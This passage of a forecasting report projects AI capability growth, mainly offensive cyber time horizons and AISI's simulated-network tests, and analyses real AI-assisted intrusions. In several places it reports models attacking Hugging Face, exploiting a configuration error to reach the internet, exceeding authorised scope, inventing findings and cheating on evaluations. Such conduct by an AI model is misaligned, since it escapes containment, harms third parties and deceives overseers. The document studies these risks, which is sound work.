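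The conversion is uncertain because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so some of those 15 points may come from better algorithms. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 11.5 points, the same 14 points a year would imply growth of about 16 times a year, close to the case with compute on trend. If it added only 9 points, the implied growth would be about 36 times a year, more than the fastest case in the table. Using the index to tell which case is right would require a better estimate of what compute alone contributes. Even then, the total would be a better guide to general ability than to loss, because loss responds so weakly to extra compute.

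### When AI does the research

All three cases assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate. It could speed up if AI systems do more of the research, because better algorithms would produce more capable models, which would in turn find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute:

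return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 on the ECI. The effect of capability on research must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

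The best available evidence on that number comes mostly from Anthropic. In a survey, its engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had given no clear gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

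An average over two years could still hide a recent acceleration. If the fourfold gain had all come in the last ten points, each would have added about 15%, right at the threshold. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures show that researchers use AI more and that it helps them more, but not how much faster the company discovers better algorithms, since lines of code are a poor measure of research.

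In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam raised a similar objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite the company's progress elsewhere. More recent results are mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The model also made a huge jump on a test of how much it could cut the training time of a small language model, but he found it hard to tell from OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index whether overall progress was faster than the trend.

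A model can be good at speeding up a small training run without improving research as a whole. If two necessary steps each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one, the total saving cannot exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven contributions to produce bursts of growth that stall when the part AI can't improve becomes the limit. Research could also run short of compute for experiments, however many ideas AI systems produce.

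The paper describes acceleration as more likely in narrow areas such as software development and mathematics than across all useful abilities. If this is right, feedback would raise projections for cybersecurity sooner than those for biology. Even feedback below the threshold matters, because it can speed up progress while developers keep adding staff and compute. The case with a sixfold efficiency gain can be used to test how moderate feedback would affect a projection to 2029, but current evidence doesn't justify making it the central forecast.

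### Pauses and held-back models

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company fixed flaws that its agents had found in their restricted environments, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

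OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. So by the start of December 2026, neither the September pause nor the shelved release was still stopping OpenAI from training or releasing its most capable models.

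Delays this short make little difference to a three-year projection. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, stopping all progress for two months leaves it 36% lower at any later date. The case with slower compute ends up 94% below the case with compute on trend, and a pause would have to stop all progress for about a year to have a similar effect. OpenAI's pauses also affected only one company. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, according to thezvi, so if OpenAI stopped for longer, Anthropic could still advance the frontier.

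Shelving a release affects a projection differently from pausing training, because the developer already has the model. OpenAI could use GPT-6.1 Astra internally before any customer could use its successor. A forecast should therefore specify whether it covers the best model that exists or the best one publicly available.

A longer halt across the industry remains possible. Bloomberg notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development, and public opposition or new laws could force them to. Giving such a halt its own scenario and probability is better than slightly lowering the growth rate in every case. If there is a 20% chance of a one-year halt, the case with compute on trend ends at 225 times today's effective compute with the halt and about 3,400 times without it.

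## Extending the trend in the length of cyber tasks

Projecting effective compute gives an estimate of general ability, which a forecaster must then relate to the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A more direct method is to measure the length of the longest tasks each new model can complete, plot the results against the date and extend the line. METR introduced this method for software engineering in March 2025, and other researchers soon applied it to offensive cybersecurity, the work of breaking into systems.

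### How to measure a time horizon

Testers start with tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours, and find out how long a skilled person takes on each one, ideally by timing someone. They run a model on all the tasks and record its successes and failures. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so they fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

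Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from five minutes to ten lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from five hours to ten.

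On METR's original suite of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two horizons determine β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.39. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by log₂(289/27) = 3.42 halvings. So β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

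On the same curve, requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon to about seven minutes at 90% and under two minutes at 95%. The curve also gives the model a 33% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, so the model should sometimes succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

The last step is to fit an exponential across models. Testers take the best models of each period, plot the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and draw a straight line. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

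H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

With a doubling time of four months, 3.42 doublings take about 14 months. If β stayed the same, the best models would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time today.

### METR's software trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and 2025. The estimate depended heavily on the period chosen. In early work, the horizon doubled about every six months for models from 2023 onwards and about every three months for models from 2024 alone. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 39 if it doubled every 207 days, and 4,096 if it doubled every three months.

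METR judged that no extrapolation from such a short period would be robust. It therefore wrote very short tasks, some taking a person less than two seconds, so that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would succeed often enough to have a measurable horizon. This extended the period the trend covers, but it also made projections of progress after 2025 depend partly on how models from 2019 and 2020 performed.

Later results suggest a faster rate than the long-run average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

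### The cyber series

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) made an early estimate of the 50% horizon using a hacking competition in March 2025, for which 8,129 human teams had registered. It compared the AI agents' results with the times of the top 1% of human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10%. Competitions provide human times under realistic pressure, but a single event gives only one estimate of the horizon, and measuring a trend requires testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

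Peters (2025) produced such a trend in a self-funded project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He combined five benchmarks with 552 tasks in all. The tasks ranged from commands that an expert types in a second to a challenge that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019.

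Most of the human times rested on weak evidence. For the 40 hardest tasks, Peters mostly used records of when the first team in a competition submitted the answer. He estimated nearly all the rest, often with help from a language model, and said that as a software engineer he relied on it heavily for long and complex tasks. Each model made one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command) on the competition tasks. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters attributed to chance. He also thought it nearly certain that some models had seen many of the tasks in training.

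METR's software horizon was about an hour at the time, ten times as long as Peters's. Peters suggests that elite competition teams work much faster than the professional developers METR timed. If people in one study are always five times as fast as in another, every horizon comes out five times shorter, which shifts the forecast dates but not the doubling time. A tenfold difference in level is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months at Peters's rate, so a forecaster who takes the rate from one series and the starting point from another can easily be off by more than a year.

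In a later note, Peters listed the weaknesses of this study and announced an extension with Jack Payne that would add real software flaws, repeat each run and pay a security professional for time estimates. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus's 2026 study therefore improves on his first but isn't independent of it.

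Clark, in *Import AI 452*, describes a new Lyptus dataset of 291 tasks, for which ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. Going from 30 seconds in November 2019 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 takes 8.6 doublings in 75 months, or one every 8.7 months. This is a little faster than the fitted 9.8 months, as expected when the last points lie above the line.

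Joining Peters's series to Lyptus's would badly exaggerate progress. Peters found a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025. Doubling every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured over three hours, about ten times that. Such a rise in eight months would require the horizon to double about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference must come from the studies' different tasks, human times and limits on each attempt.

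AISI has a third series, based on its own suite of self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Experts have been timed completing over a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates of how long the rest would take. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability had fallen to 4.7 months.

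| Series | Source of human times | Limit on each attempt | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates; competition records for the hardest tasks | 15 or 25 tool calls on competition tasks | 6 minutes at 50% | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours at 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
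| AISI, November 2025 and February 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks; expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months; then 4.7 since late 2024 |

AISI calls the drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months an acceleration. Part of the drop may reflect the choice of period, because the eight-month trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* went back to early 2023, while the newer estimate starts with the reasoning models of late 2024. But Lyptus and METR also find faster growth in recent years on different tasks, so the acceleration is unlikely to be a fluke of one test suite. All three groups tested many of the same models, however, so the same few unusually strong releases could explain all three results.

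The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how soon people without access to the leading companies' models might reach a given horizon. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which is one doubling at the recent rate. AISI later found that, on 70 of its tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the most capable closed models released four months earlier.

### Why AISI caps the tokens

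AISI allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. The cap keeps results comparable between older and newer models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that the cap understates what these models can do.

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens probably leads it to understate what models can do by a large margin. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the AI security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in that test only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so a real attacker would have little reason to stop at 2.5 million. In December 2026, Help Net Security's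 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on a simulated company network used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times AISI's cap.

Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened its 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. At Lyptus's recent rate of progress, that increase of 1.8 doublings would take ten months. Stating the token budget in a forecast is therefore as important as stating the date.

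The ten-month figure may be too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at its failures, so its score could not fall. Some of the gain would then come from the extra attempt, and a full rerun at 10 million tokens would probably give a shorter horizon.

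A constant token cap also hides part of the rate of improvement, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Lyptus's researchers think their own trend understates this rate. This may not apply equally to other kinds of work, since AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens don't keep helping on all software tasks.

### Seven months on from Claude Sonnet 4.5

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, in April 2026. AISI's two doubling times give these forecasts for the best model at that point:

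- doubling every 8 months: 16 × 2^(7/8) ≈ 29 minutes
- doubling every 4.7 months: 16 × 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 45 minutes.

AISI's suite contained six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

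Even the faster of the two trends was almost certainly too slow, though an 80% horizon of 45 minutes doesn't rule out success on an eight-hour task. If success fell off with task length as steeply as in METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with that horizon would complete such a task about half the time. If the six tasks were independent, it would have about a 1 in 64 chance of solving them all, and less if it had to do so repeatedly. With a horizon of 29 minutes, the chance would be below 1 in 100. The slope may be different for AISI's suite, but it would have to be much shallower to make the result likely.

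Because of the same result, AISI could not say how far off the forecast was. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough for it to start failing. If it succeeds on all the longest tasks, a horizon of several hours and one of several weeks can fit the results about equally well. The upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore very large, and AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

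Six tasks are also a small sample. If Mythos Preview had an 80% chance on each, it would solve all six about a quarter of the time, so its perfect record doesn't prove an 80% horizon of eight hours. AISI has few measurements of how long these tasks take humans, and the tasks could be easier for a model than their length suggests. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks with an allowance of 50 million tokens. The tasks it failed may have been hard for some reason other than length.

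### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the jump differently. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index, and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

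Several of the fifteen benchmarks were also close to saturation, which had made the two models look more similar than they were. Newer tests, in which a model must build working attacks on known flaws in browsers and operating systems, showed a clear difference between them. Epoch found less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Epoch's index includes AISI's tests, so its confirmation is only partly independent.

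Epoch's figure gives a rough estimate of the horizon that AISI couldn't measure. Seven extra months at a doubling time of 4.7 months would raise the forecast from 45 minutes to about two hours. If the horizon were two hours, the slope from METR's suite implies about a 7% chance that the model would solve all six long tasks, which is low but not negligible. The true 80% horizon could just as well have been 12 hours or more.

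This uncertainty about the starting point also affects any new projection. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, if it started from either value in April 2026.

| Horizon in April 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | December 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 12 hours | December 2026 | June 2027 |

The date shifts by about a year at the faster rate and by 21 months at the slower one, depending on which starting point is right, so better measurement of current models would help as much as a better estimate of the trend. AISI also couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If the trend has sped up, all four dates are too late.

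AISI's doubling times from February 2026 appear to be its latest for cyber tasks. Adding tasks that take several days or weeks would let it measure horizons again, but an expert would have to spend that long on each one, and a reliable estimate needs several experts and many tasks. AISI has instead been building harder simulated networks.

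## Testing the cyber trend on simulated and real networks

Most of AISI's short tasks test a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills, decide what to try next and recover from mistakes. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI researcher explains that capture-the-flag tasks are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models, and barely represent how defenders monitor their networks. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, where they have to attack a whole network.

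In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams did, but the human teams far outperformed them on the final, multi-step challenges. These are the company's own results, reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

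Part of the difference is due to errors compounding, as they do when every token of an answer must be right. If all 32 steps of an attack must succeed, a model completes it 19% of the time at 95% reliability per step, and 72% of the time at 99%. But some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry, so testers have to measure directly how often it completes the whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

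AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national access to frontier AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

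A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

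These results are less surprising than Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest of AISI's short tasks. AISI's two doubling times implied an 80% horizon of 29 or 45 minutes. If success fell with task length as it did in METR's software tests, models with those horizons would complete a 20-hour task 31% or 37% of the time, respectively. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time. The comparison is rough because the slope comes from software tasks and AISI measured its trend with a tight token cap. The two predicted rates are also so close that results from one range of this length are little help in deciding between the doubling times.

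Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs, and Yellow reports that no earlier model had finished it. Within a few months of Claude Opus 4.6, a single model could sometimes complete both simulations. In April, AISI limited its conclusion to systems with "weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

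### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

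The Zero Energy network has separate corporate, management and research parts, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI told the models to gain control of the research part and gave them no hints. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that AISI had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

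| Model | Release in 2026 | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

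GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that it is reliable on this range. A model with a 78% chance of success per attempt would manage that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher. It was also almost three times as fast as a model released about ten weeks earlier. Both models had perfect scores, so a test that recorded only success or failure would not have shown that improvement.

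Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This matters for projection because a model can do well on a planted weakness by recognising something familiar, whereas Zero Energy had no known solution and the models had to work one out. Testers also had no set solution on which to time an expert, so the result is hard to place on a time-horizon chart.

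### What AISI had expected

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than they predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

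AISI had predicted that no model released before January would succeed, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, did. The prediction was wrong by at least four months, and the full error is unknown because AISI did not predict when a model would first succeed. Four months is slightly less than AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, so a forecaster with roughly the right trend could have made the same mistake by misjudging how hard the range was.

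The test also differed slightly from the one AISI had made its prediction about, because a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. We don't know how long Zero Energy would have lasted without the error, so the result is weaker evidence of a bad forecast than the headlines suggest.

AISI now warns that models could surpass new ranges before it finishes building them. If models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy.

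*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI also sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That reasonably describes the year's results, but it only weakly supports a particular rate. AISI has so far tested three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI, and a change from no successes to complete success shows only that the limit lies somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI plans to test other companies' models.

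### What the range left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Someone using the public versions would first have to get around them. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker still has some chance of getting through.

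Zero Energy also had no security team. It ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A US government exercise, which did not involve AI attackers, suggests how much this could matter. Within 20 minutes, one organisation's security team had isolated all three of the machines that the testers first compromised, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 46 times as long. But when the testers resumed from a position inside the network, they still found routes to important systems, so a fast response did not make up for weak configuration.

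The configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. This is the most serious limit on what the result shows about breaking into a company, because it shows what the models could do once inside but not whether they could have got in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test both an outside and an inside starting point in the next version. But the head start alone can't explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

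AISI turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the network's machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to obtain one administrator's stored credential, not steal research or cause damage. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The network was also unusual in being small and having no real users, no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real companies. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Cloud services might stop an attack that worked here or offer new ways in, and old systems usually make an attacker's work easier.

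AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their performance. That is a fair description of the models' ability under the test conditions, but the findings don't set a minimum for how well the models would do against a company with a security team.

### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI concludes that both Astra models can compromise a simulated, hardened network without help or a known route. It regards this as substantial progress but asks readers to keep its caveats in mind. The NCSC has to advise organisations, so it considers how well real networks are defended as well as what the models can do.

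In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. But he doesn't take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

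Haigh bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The agency also thought Zero Energy was probably better defended than many real company networks, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The two bodies' assessments are compatible, because a model that can't breach the best-defended company may still breach many others, and an attacker can choose among thousands of targets.

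The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but that helps only if defenders react in time. It had reported in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to spot. Haigh now advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to install security updates on exposed systems within hours.

### Evidence from real attacks

In the best-documented AI-run campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some, so people had to check its work.

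This case shows that AI agents could do much of the work of a real intrusion a year before the Astra models, though the estimate comes from the company whose model the group used. It doesn't show how success rates have changed since, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for a later campaign against comparable targets.

More recent incidents are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post reports AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, an AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some of its online services down for days. Neither report shows how much of the work AI did or whether the attackers could have succeeded without it.

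In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's production systems. This is direct evidence that frontier models can compromise a real company, but it comes from one unintended target and is weak evidence about the average company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that calling the models "rogue" distracts from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They attribute much of the near-term risk to how companies deploy and contain their models.

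Counting incidents would not give a reliable trend either. Victims do not always disclose attacks, and investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI. A rise in reported cases could reflect more attacks, better detection or more interest from journalists.

### Doubts about whether scores carry over

Woodward and Rogoyski think laboratory tests are good evidence of the direction of progress but not of how far it has gone. They point out that developers need vast investment and have a commercial reason to advertise how powerful, even dangerous, their models are. They stress that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar failings, such as missing updates and default passwords. In their view, as of August 2026, AI did not give attackers access to organisations with sound basic security.

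Zero Energy weakens that last argument, because the Astra models succeeded even though the range followed many recommended practices. It does not refute the argument, because the models started with access they were not supposed to have.

Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which requires models to find unknown flaws in real systems.

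| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better at every level except the highest, so its progress extended beyond AISI's simulation. But a model that solved every completed run of Zero Energy still failed most of the hard challenges here, so a perfect score on one network is a poor predictor of success against other targets.

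Cheating can also distort the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model takes a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. Evaluators therefore also need to examine how a model succeeded.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43, at an average of $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The semifinalists found 37% a year earlier.

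Results on real software have also improved. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while a group that shared information found 266. AISI tested frontier models on a copy of its own research platform for two weeks and says it found and fixed several real problems.

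These gains reduce harm only when someone repairs the flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already be finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to test and install updates across many machines without interrupting work. The same advance could still help an organisation that installs updates within hours, while hurting one that takes months. Scores on attack tests alone can't show whether the harm or the benefit will be larger across the economy.

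### The Critical threshold and the open-weight delay

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in the autumn. AISI says its results on Zero Energy support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

Apart from the unintended head start, Zero Energy closely matches the part of OpenAI's definition that concerns novel attacks on hardened targets. A model can also meet the threshold by building zero-day exploits for many critical systems, but Zero Energy is weaker evidence that the models can do this. GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's Elite challenges makes this ability harder to establish from public evidence.

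When an open-weight model reaches a threshold that a closed model has already crossed, the problem becomes wider because users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards and no company can cut off their access. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

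The delay depends on the test for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that month. AISI and its American counterpart found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, close to the 16 steps Claude Opus 4.6 reached five months earlier. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws on average, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in attacking a weakly defended network than in building difficult exploits.

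Cheaper models can be useful without matching frontier models. Johnson reports that the security company XBOW found cheaper models can now handle moderately complex tasks that they would have failed half a year earlier. Users can also afford to run them many times on the same problem, which sometimes produces better results than a frontier model.

If open-weight models continue to trail by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, they would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. The NCSC uses a delay of 4 to 6 months and expects comparable open models during 2027. These dates assume that Chinese and other developers keep releasing their best models openly, and that the delay is as short for hard exploits as for AISI's usual tasks. Kimi K3's uneven results are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

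## Measuring the trend in biology, from written tests to the laboratory

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, but they can't let a model, or a volunteer using one, make a biological weapon, so they measure parts of the work. Question tests measure how well a model answers biology questions, planning tests measure how well people can design a project with its help, and laboratory trials measure whether people using it can carry out harmless tasks that need similar skills to making a weapon. Question tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, so they provide most of the data on the trend. Laboratory trials come closest to measuring whether a model could help someone cause real harm, but researchers have published only one large trial.

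### What models know

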